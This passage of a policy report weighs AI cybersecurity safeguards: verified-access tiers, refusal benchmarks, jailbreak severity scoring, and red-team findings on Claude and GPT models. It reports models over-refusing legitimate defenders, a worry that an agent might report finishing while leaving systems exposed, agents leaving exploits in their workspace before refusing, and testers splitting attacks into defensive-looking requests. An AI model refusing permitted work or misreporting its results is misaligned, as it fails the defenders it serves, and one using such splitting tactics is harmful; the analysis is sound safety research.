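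OpenAI and Anthropic reply that small defenders can benefit without direct access to the models. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described a partner programme that lets approved security firms use OpenAI's models in the products and services they sell. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Mythos 5 would be available through Anthropic's own security tool and, later, through its partners' tools. It also announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. OpenAI had earlier offered defenders $10 million in credits, giving preference to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

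This works well for a hospital that would never have run a security model itself, but less well for a maintainer who understands the code better than any outside firm. Anthropic lets an approved firm's staff use the model for a client and deliver a finished report or patch, but the client can't prompt the model or see its raw answers. These limits make the service harder to misuse, though they also prevent the client from asking the model why it made a change.

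Developers may also exclude people because of their location. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI restricts access in places it considers high-risk. These concerns are reasonable, since even an honest researcher may have to hand over their account if their government demands it.

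But the maintainer of a widely used library may live in an excluded country, leaving users everywhere dependent on someone who can't get the best help with repairs. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. Until then, someone with access could find the flaws and send the maintainer tested patches, as OpenAI's Patch the Planet does for selected projects.

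### Who decides, and what if they get it wrong?

Verified access also gives AI companies the power to decide who counts as a defender. Qiaeru's blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) makes this complaint in its title. The companies have a commercial interest in the decision because they sell security products and an applicant may be a rival. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

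OpenAI replies that the programme should serve many kinds of defender, including public institutions, nonprofits, maintainers and researchers as well as businesses, according to SecurityBrief UK. That is only an intention, and the rules on individuals have since become tighter. Anthropic's published list of acceptable evidence is a better answer, because applicants can at least see what the company expects and prepare for it. An independent appeal would be better still. Leaving the whole decision to a government would create different problems, as Anthropic's foreign users found in June, when they lost access to Fable 5 because of a single letter.

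Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access, the most powerful level of access. Officials may know about threats that a company can't see, but a power company in another country might hesitate to tell the US government which of its own systems it plans to attack in a test.

Approved access can also be misused, even when the decision to grant it was sound. An employee may abuse it, or a criminal may steal the account. A stolen account of this kind is worth far more than an ordinary one because the model does nearly everything it is asked. Qiaeru reports that in spring 2026 outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had meant only for selected organisations, and adds that such restrictions mostly stop people who ask for access. The post does not describe what the outsiders did with the model, and a single blog is weak evidence. But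 OpenAI also includes compromised accounts of trusted users among the threats it plans for.

The companies respond by requiring stricter security from approved users. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to use a second login step and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they must use a login method that resists phishing and can no longer use long-lived keys. Organisations in the higher tiers also need background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. If an organisation in one of these tiers gives access to more people than its limit allows, all its workspaces on Anthropic's developer platform lose access until the number is back within the limit.

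These measures should make theft harder and limit how many people could misuse the access. They again favour large organisations, because a volunteer can buy a security key but can't easily run background checks or manage a fleet of devices. Anthropic relies partly on customers' statements that the controls are in place, so a careless company could pass the check and still have its account stolen.

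## How can a policy be tested for both kinds of error?

A developer's safeguards can fail by letting a model help an attacker or by making it refuse a defender, and a bad policy can easily pass a test that counts only one of these errors. If a researcher sends only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. If all the requests are legitimate, a model with no safeguards gets the best score.

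For years, safety researchers mostly counted harmful answers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that tests such as HarmBench treat every refusal as a success. However, CyberSecEval 2 measured false refusals on invented security challenges, OR-Bench measured them more generally, and FORTRESS counted both false refusals and successful jailbreaks.

### Requests from people known to be defenders

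False refusals are usually hard to count because nobody knows who sent a request or why. Campbell and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI avoided this problem by using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They counted refusals by three models from 2024.

| Requests | Share refused |
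|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With an attack-related word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such a word | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| With both an attack-related word and a statement of authorisation | 50.0% |
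| System hardening (making a system harder to break into) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

These models refused vulnerability assessment, which is close to finding flaws, about half as often as they refused hardening, which is closer to fixing them. In June 2026, however, Fable 5 was stricter about finding flaws than about fixing them.

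The attack-related words explain fewer of the refusals than the table suggests. Judging by the rates, only about one request in twenty contained any of the 11 words on the researchers' list, and roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were of requests that contained none. Campbell and colleagues also trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a program that used the general meaning of a request scored 0.83, while one that used only the listed words and statements of authorisation scored 0.57. The models seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled a harmful one, which is a problem for defenders, who have to ask about attacks.

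Students who said they had permission got less help. When the researchers removed that statement from the requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Attackers often pretend to be security researchers, so the models may have learned to treat such claims as a trick. A model has good reason to give little weight to a claim that anyone can type. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists as a weakness that the new model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. But a model that becomes less helpful when an honest person explains their work makes the opposite error. Verified access avoids the problem because the developer checks the claim outside the conversation.

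The refusal rates are approximate. Campbell and colleagues searched the answers automatically for phrases such as "I can't help" and "potentially malicious", though a helpful answer about malware might also contain the second phrase. When three of them read 200 answers, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the search had marked 50%. They concluded that their published rates are upper limits, but this may not hold for the full set. Their figures imply that the search wrongly marked 35 answers in the sample and missed 5 real refusals. Unmarked answers greatly outnumber marked ones in the full set, so missed refusals count for more there. If the same error rates held, the overall rate would still be about 12%. The rates for individual tasks are less reliable, since the search probably makes more mistakes on subjects like malware.

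Some of the refusals may also have been correct. In one example, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train competitors. The purpose was legitimate, but Anthropic's later list puts password attacks in a category that Fable 5 should block unless the company knows who is asking. The study included no requests from attackers, so it can't show whether Llama, which refused the fewest defenders, would also help the most attackers.

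### What the models of 2026 refuse

Anthropic has tested newer models for both kinds of error with its coding tool, Claude Code. The test used 61 requests that break Anthropic's rules, such as creating malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as checking a website for flaws. Each model received every request ten times.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
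|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |

Each set has 61 requests, so a single request changes a score by 1.6 percentage points, and most of these differences are tiny. The exception is Opus 5, which refused clearly fewer malicious requests. It would have ranked first in a test of permitted requests alone, because it completed the most of them.

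These models appear far less likely to refuse defenders than those of 2024, though the two sets of requests are too different for a direct comparison. Anthropic also ran the test without the classifiers that guard Fable 5.1, so the results show only what the model itself declines, and a classifier can still block a defender's request. Anthropic's broader test of harmless requests on 16 sensitive subjects also left out the classifiers. Fable 5.1 refused none of these requests when it had no standing instructions. With the instructions it has on the Claude website, it refused only 0.34%, and its rate of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 94.67% to 99.53%.

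The classifiers had their own tests, which come fairly close to scoring exploiting, finding and fixing separately. Fable 5.1's classifiers scored at the top of the scale on harmful security work, including writing exploits. For finding flaws, Anthropic distinguishes source code, which programmers write and read, from compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs because attackers often have only that version. It blocked fewer defensive searches than Fable 5 and about as few as Opus 5. On defensive coding, including patches for known flaws, it blocked far fewer requests than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5.

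For the defensive coding test, Anthropic took real security conversations with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Real conversations make the test more realistic than invented requests would, but this selection may leave out the hardest cases. For instance, a conversation in which a programmer attacks a program to check a patch might not count as purely defensive. Open-ended fixes don't have a separate score.

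Figures for all users are harder to interpret. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a rate of false refusals. The total also includes sessions from people who never ask about security. If only 2% of sessions concerned security, Anthropic could block all of them and still stay below 5%.

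Comparing versions can reveal more. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. If both statements are right and users were asking for similar things, most of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity blocks were probably unnecessary. Those blocks would have considerably hindered defenders, a problem that the earlier tests of the model without its classifiers did not reveal.

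OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra covered only harmful requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged its limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. Fortune (2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks Astra to help find and patch a flaw and is refused because the model mistakes the request for an attack. OpenAI came closest to measuring this loss when it compared Astra's proof-of-concept work with and without Daybreak Blue. The comparison shows how much an unapproved defender loses when trying to prove that a flaw is real, but not how often Astra refuses ordinary requests to find or fix one.

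### How bad is each mistake?

A refusal rate treats every mistake as equally serious. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks instead rates how serious each one is, on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools offer | The results match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
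| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes a lot of skill and effort | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | The technique is already public or very easy to find |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Assessors can raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it.

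In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021 would have been rated serious, but the same jailbreak with the same result would get level 0 today.

This method would probably rate "fix this code" as either nearly harmless or very serious, depending on the capability gain. The prompt is three words long, works on almost any program and is now public, so it would score high on breadth and discoverability. But other models could find every flaw in Amazon's report, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated level 0. If the same prompt had revealed flaws that only Mythos 5 could find, the rating could have been near the top. Most of the disagreement between Anthropic and the government was about capability gain.

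The draft usefully makes people state what they are comparing a model with. But somebody has to decide which tools count as widely available, and a developer would prefer a long list.

Refusals have no similar scale, although their consequences vary just as much. A student whose question is refused can reword it and lose a minute, but an AI agent cleaning up after a break-in may be unable to reword anything. Campbell and colleagues worry that such an agent could leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished. They want developers to measure how refusals affect the work as well as how often they happen.

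### What outside testers found

Anthropic hired several companies to try to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for published flaws. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible failures.

In one of these, the model had found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, including requests for fixes and for tests to check them. Six of the ten produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got one only when a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results on their own.

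These cases show that help with fixing can contribute to an exploit, though only after a lot of manual work. A test that grades one request at a time would have missed this, because each of Fable 5.1's answers was acceptable under Anthropic's policy and would have been marked correct.

Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker on 24 files that each contained a known flaw. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, both of which the policy permits, but it did not obtain any working exploits. A third company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. It described the model's refusals as "consistently restrictive in cyber tasks". This is reassuring about attackers, but defenders could complain that the same restrictiveness blocks their work.

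Government testers have said much less in public. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong, but that judgement too concerns attackers. The British government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a pilot project that used leading models to defend public bodies. A pilot without a comparison group can show that models are useful to defenders, but not how much they add or how much refusals hinder them.

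### Trials with people

The Frontier Model Forum found that almost all of its members' danger thresholds concern uplift for attackers, while only some of their policies mention the effect on defenders. Trials that compare people with and without a model also focus more on attackers than on defenders.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest study, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half of them using AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In most comparisons, the models made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed an attack, and hardly anyone completed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among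 novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices may therefore gain more from AI, but the evidence is weak.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more further attempts. Aguirre and colleagues say this made participants less efficient, so refusals slow would-be attackers somewhat. But the trial doesn't show how much more participants would have achieved if the models had never refused. A developer would need to know this to judge its safeguards.

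The results were out of date four weeks after they appeared. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with little guidance, at a total cost of less than $20. They concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now do what most participants had failed to do. They added that AI may also be helping defenders, and that tests of attack alone don't measure this.

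Trials with defenders are smaller, and most have little to do with repairing code. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 58 people who had to recognise phishing messages or signs of an intrusion. With a language model's help, they raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions.

Contests provide larger samples but weaker comparisons. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, as reported in IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams had weaker results, the opposite of the tentative pattern in Aguirre and colleagues' trial. The teams apparently chose whether to use AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) makes a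 much smaller comparison, between one novice who had an AI tool and 29 people who had entered a contest the year before.

The trial that comes closest to testing open-ended fixes has only reached its pilot stage. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan to give 60 freelance programmers short programs with flaws taken from real projects, without telling them what kind of flaw each program has or where it is. Each programmer will repair two programs with a language model and two without. Hidden tests will check whether each patch removes the flaw or only satisfies the tests the programmer could see.

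In the pilot, eight doctoral students submitted 16 repairs made with the model and 16 made without it. They took 13.8 minutes on average with the model and 15.6 without it. Half of the repairs made with the model passed all the security tests, compared with 44% of the others. The researchers had expected the model to produce more patches that only looked correct, but it produced none, while the students working alone produced two. These results are not strong evidence because so few people took part. The pilot also used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the full trial will use only free models.

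None of these trials scores finding, fixing and exploiting separately for the same people. Aguirre and colleagues' participants had to find and exploit flaws within the same challenge. Biolo and colleagues will time diagnosis and repair together, so if the freelancers are faster with a model, the result won't show whether it helped them more to find the flaw or to fix it. Researchers have come closer to separate scores with AI agents. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), for example, reports that agents detected flaws in 60.9% of cases, patched them in 54.3% and broke into the opposing system in 28.3%.

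## Which rule for finding and fixing flaws holds up best?

*Navigating Dual-Use*, an essay by the AI security company Irregular, argues that any refusal policy will sometimes block a defender and sometimes help an attacker, and that developers should weigh both errors explicitly. Better information about a request can reduce both kinds of error.

Irregular lists five ways a developer can handle a request: allow it, allow it but monitor the user, allow it after verification, refuse it and monitor the user, or simply refuse it. The choice can depend on how likely such a request is to be harmful, how much expertise the answer supplies, what the user has asked before, and timing. For example, Irregular thinks a developer might reasonably block requests to write exploits for newly published flaws but allow them for older flaws that most systems should have patched.

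Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, developed this approach into five ratings for each request. The two harm ratings measure how much of an attack the answer would carry out and how much damage that attack could do. The two benefit ratings measure how much the answer would improve a defender's security and how often legitimate users ask for such things. The fifth rating, technical complexity, counts toward both harm and benefit, because an expert-level answer can help a novice attacker or a novice defender.

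They illustrate the first rating with a request to scan a private program. Looking for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing an exploit for each flaw is the main technical work of an attack. Finding targets online and running the exploits against them completes nearly the whole attack.

The ratings don't depend on what the user says about their purpose. Three leading models refused a request to copy password files from cloud storage and delete the logs, but agreed to the same request when it had a different introduction. The developer still has to decide which requests the model should refuse. Under the strictest of the paper's example policies, a model would refuse to improve the security of a DNS configuration file, although the request contributes almost nothing to an attack.

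### Seven rules and four cases

Published sources propose or imply seven simpler rules:

- Decide by the kind of task, as Anthropic did when it sorted security work into four categories for Fable 5.
- Decide by uplift, as Anthropic did when it tried to block the discovery of flaws that other models would miss.
- Decide by who is asking and with what authority. Both large developers do this through verified access. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) gives the principle that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".
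- Decide by whether the code is the user's own, a condition in Anthropic's current rule for the public.
- Decide by the form of the output, giving the patch but withholding the exploit. OpenAI's safe completions work roughly this way.
- Decide by whether someone stands ready to fix the flaw. None of the sources proposes this as a rule for models, but disclosure norms imply it, since a finder reports a flaw to whoever can repair it.
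- Leave the whole loop of finding, fixing and testing open, as Moussouris argues.

Four cases show how the rules differ. The maintainer of an open-source library asks a model to fix one of her files, without naming a flaw. An unverified user asks a model to find flaws in another company's firmware (the software built into a device), which outsiders usually have only in compiled form. A hospital must protect a medical device with a known flaw that nobody can patch. A contractor has repaired a client's program and needs a test that shows the patch works.

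A good rule should let the model help the maintainer, the hospital and the contractor. The firmware request is much harder to judge, because the user could be a researcher who will report the flaws or a criminal who will use them. Few of the sources discuss these exact cases, so most entries in the table are inferences from the rules themselves.

| Rule | Maintainer's file | Another company's firmware | Hospital's device | Contractor's test |
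|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Allow | Refuse | Allow protective settings | Refuse if the test is an exploit |
| Uplift | Allow, except for the hardest flaws | Allow, except for the hardest flaws | Allow, since the flaw is known | Allow if other tools could write the test |
| Who is asking | Allow | Refuse until the user is verified | Allow, with more help if verified | Allow if verified and authorised |
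| User's own code | Allow | Refuse | Unclear, as the hospital owns the device but not its code | Refuse, unless the client's permission counts |
| Form of the output | Give the patch | Describe the flaws but write no exploit | Give protective settings | Give a milder test |
| Someone ready to fix | Allow | Allow only if the manufacturer will hear of the flaws | Refuse, unless protection counts as a fix | Allow |
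| Whole loop open | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

### Judging the task or the output

A rule based on the kind of task is easy to explain, but a task can look harmless and still be part of an attack. Anthropic's list treats the defensive configuration of firewalls as benign and prohibits the sabotage of medical devices, but an example from Linder and colleagues would be harder to classify. In it, a user asks an agent to update a hospital's backup power system to recommended settings. Most of the request is maintenance, but it includes a condition that could kill patients by delaying emergency power unless the user's own account is still active.

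An attacker can also split a forbidden task into permitted ones. Irregular notes that a port scanner, a tool that looks for ways into a computer, is just a program that counts through a list combined with one that tries to connect. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as an attack made up of small requests. They therefore consider ratings of single requests necessary but insufficient, and want developers to look across a user's requests as well.

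Deciding by the form of the output works well for the hospital. OpenAI describes how network companies can use filters and configuration changes to block likely attacks until a patch arrives. The hospital needs the same protection permanently, and the model can help with it without providing an exploit. The maintainer gets her patch too. But the rule also gives the unverified user a description of the firmware's flaws, and it gives the contractor a version scanner or something similar instead of a real test.

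Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested how well ten models distinguish safe outputs from risky ones. For each of 430 known flaws, they asked the models to find and explain a flaw in the source code, write a proof of concept, and write an exploit. They counted all the explanations as safe and all the exploits as risky. Three security experts rated each proof of concept by how much work it would leave an attacker to do. On this basis, 157 were safe and 273 risky.

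A model that explained every flaw and refused everything else would accept 430 of the 587 safe requests, or 73%, and refuse all 703 risky ones. When the researchers combined the two rates, none of the ten models did better than this rule. GPT-6 Astra came closest because it almost followed the rule, refusing every proof of concept and exploit but only five explanations. It nearly always refused immediately, so the request had apparently triggered its safeguards before the model produced any output.

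The models that sometimes wrote a proof of concept were bad at distinguishing risky ones from safe ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safe ones and 13% of the risky ones. Opus 4.8 refused the safe ones more often than the risky ones, at 93% and 76%. The distinction is hard for people too. In 18% of the pairs of expert ratings compared, one rating was on the safe side and the other on the risky side.

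These results make a crude output rule look better than one might expect, at least until models can judge a proof of concept more accurately. However, the researchers decided in advance that explaining a flaw is always safe, which Anthropic disputes for the hardest flaws. They also didn't ask for any patches, so the test included nothing like the maintainer's request.

Safeguards can also behave very differently from the stated rule. Anthropic says users may look for flaws in their own source code, but Opus 5.5 accepted only about half of the requests to find and explain a flaw. The test used other people's code, which may account for some of the refusals, but a maintainer who pastes in her own file gives a classifier much the same input.

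Agents create another problem for an output rule because they write files as they work. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra ended by refusing but had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace. A developer who wants to withhold exploits has to stop the agent before it writes them.

### Judging the uplift

The uplift rule is the only one based directly on whether a refusal would achieve anything. If any scanner can find the firmware's flaws, refusing to look for them protects nobody. But the rule works badly for the maintainer when her file contains a very difficult flaw. She needs help because she can't find the flaw herself and other models would miss it, but under the rule those are reasons not to help her.

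The rule also requires a comparison with every other available tool. Irregular's measure of technical complexity avoids this because it is based on how much human expertise a task would take, from a complete beginner to someone with ten or more years in the field. A developer can estimate that from the request, although Linder and colleagues' experts disagreed about some tasks. But help with a task that requires great expertise can still give an attacker no uplift, if a free model already does it.

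Judging requests by a flaw's age causes trouble in both the contractor's case and the hospital's. Irregular's example policy would be strictest when a flaw is new, which is when a contractor who has just written a patch needs to test for it. The same policy would allow exploits for a flaw patched years ago, because most systems are safe from it, but the hospital's device may still have that flaw.

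### Who is asking, and whose code is it?

Verification suits the contractor best, because permission separates this test from an attack. But by default, Anthropic approves verified users only for work on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure. Work for clients requires a separate application for each service, which Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. If the test counts as exploit development, the contractor also needs Red Team Access, which isn't open to individuals.

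The choice of access tier matters a great deal. The Hacker News reports that on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench evaluation, Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked unverified users at the first prompt every time. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 tasks. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. A contractor who qualifies only for Defense Access might therefore gain very little if testing the patch resembles one of those tasks.

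Defense Access would be enough for most hospitals, but they have to apply before they need it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, leading models refused to help the company with critical defensive work, according to Saebo and colleagues. It used open-weight models instead. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which is quick for an application but slow for an organisation already under attack.

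Verification is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can fabricate credentials or change employers, that legitimate organisations can have malicious insiders, and that vetting by hand is hard to scale. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises a concern about competition, because security firms that used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure now also depend on an AI company's decision to give them access.

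Without verification, a model has only the user's word to go on. Saebo and colleagues tested how models respond to such claims by adding a sentence of context to requests on 50 of their tasks. When the sentence said the user was working on a lab assignment, Opus 5.5 accepted fewer safe requests (37% instead of 53%), which penalises honest students. The same sentence made GPT-5.6 Terra easier to misuse, as its refusals of risky requests fell from 55% to 21%.

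A rule based on whether the user owns the code has the same weakness, since a user can claim to own any file. Even if everyone told the truth, it would exclude useful work. Researchers routinely find and report flaws in other companies' products, and the contractor's job is to repair somebody else's program. Anthropic's verification programme partly addresses this by treating independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure as internal use. Under that programme, the hospital's device would probably count as its own infrastructure, although the hospital doesn't own the code inside it.

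The firmware user can therefore proceed legitimately by becoming verified and working within the disclosure rules. OpenAI has offered a similar route since April 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the model could help approved defenders analyse compiled software without its source code. For a firmware researcher who doesn't have the source code, that is far more useful than permission to review source code.

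### Waiting for someone who can fix it

A finding does the most good when it reaches someone who can act on it, so this rule fits the maintainer's case well. Some evidence also suggests that well-handled findings rarely lead to attacks. The Hacker News cites an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who found known attacks on only two of 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Project Glasswing. But many of the flaws were recent, and attackers may have used others unnoticed. The flaws also came from finders who reported them, so the figure doesn't show what happens when an anonymous user finds one.

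The rule works badly for the hospital if "fix" means only a patch. Nobody will ever patch the device, so the hospital wouldn't get the information it needs to put a filter in front of the device or take it off the network. Counting any effective protection as a fix solves this but makes the rule much easier to satisfy.

It is also hard to ensure that someone is ready to fix flaws once they're found. Anthropic's $35 million fund for defenders consists of credits for using Claude, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits can help maintainers write patches faster, but they don't pay for the hours maintainers spend checking those patches.

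### Leaving the whole loop open

In her post for Luta Security, Moussouris counts the tests for a patch and an explanation of why the repair matters as part of the loop. Under this rule, the maintainer and the contractor get everything they need without having to apply, wait or prove their identity. The rule also avoids having to separate finding from fixing.

It is weakest in the firmware case. Moussouris was writing about repairing code and didn't discuss an anonymous user who searches another company's device for flaws. If the loop is open to everyone, that user learns the flaws and possibly gets a working test for each, which may itself be an exploit. She would reply that the user could get the same help elsewhere. In June, she predicted that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months.

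By November her prediction looked partly right. The three open-weight models in Saebo and colleagues' test each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests, and succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. This is strong evidence that refusals no longer stop a capable attacker from getting exploits for known flaws. It is much weaker evidence about undiscovered flaws in well-protected systems, where the best closed models may still be ahead. The argument for an open loop is therefore convincing for ordinary flaws but doubtful for the hardest ones.

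### Which rules work together?

Developers already combine most of these rules. OpenAI limits output for the public and loosens those limits for verified users. Anthropic considers the kind of task, uplift, ownership and verification together. Irregular recommends verification for dual-use techniques above a certain level of complexity, and Linder and colleagues suggest using their ratings to set a different policy for each level of verification.

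Limits on output combined with verification handle the four cases better than any single rule. The maintainer gets a patch and the hospital gets protective settings without proving who they are. The contractor gets a real test after approval. Output limits don't stop the firmware user, because a description of the flaws isn't an exploit, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's extra limits on searching for flaws are also needed. The combination also fails a contractor who can't qualify and a maintainer who wants to test her own patch with an exploit.

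Some rules conflict. A developer can't both withhold exploits from everyone and leave the whole loop of finding, fixing and testing open, since some tests of a patch are exploits. It can open the loop to verified users only, but Moussouris doesn't want that because small organisations would still be left out. A rule based on ownership conflicts with disclosure norms unless the developer makes an exception for people who report flaws in other companies' products.

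The rules also differ in how much a model can check for itself. It can usually determine what task the user has requested and whether its own answer contains an exploit, but not whether the user owns the code, whether the client gave permission, or whether anyone will install the patch. With verification, the developer's staff check some of these things instead. They can check an identity or a company's registration, but they still can't confirm permission for each request. A rule based on uplift requires the developer to test what other models can find, because the model can't work this out from the conversation.

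### Which rules go out of date?

The uplift rule allows more whenever a rival releases a better model, as Anthropic acknowledges with its Log4Shell example. If a developer applies the rule consistently, its policy for ordinary flaws will therefore gradually approach Moussouris's. If it doesn't repeat its comparisons, its model will keep refusing requests that every other model accepts.

Output limits also become less effective as models improve, though less obviously, because better models need less help to turn a description into an exploit. Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models the source code and descriptions of 27 flaws for which a proof of concept would amount to a working attack. One model exploited 15 of them and the other 21. When the researchers also supplied the proof of concept, each exploited 26. Withholding it therefore still helped, but much less against the stronger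 model. The flaws had already been published, so the models' training data may have included exploits for them.

Verification and ownership don't depend on what rival models can do, and a contractor's permission will mean the same next year as it does now. But a refusal achieves little once open-weight models offer attackers equally good help. Whether someone is ready to fix the flaw will matter more over time, because more people will be able to find it.
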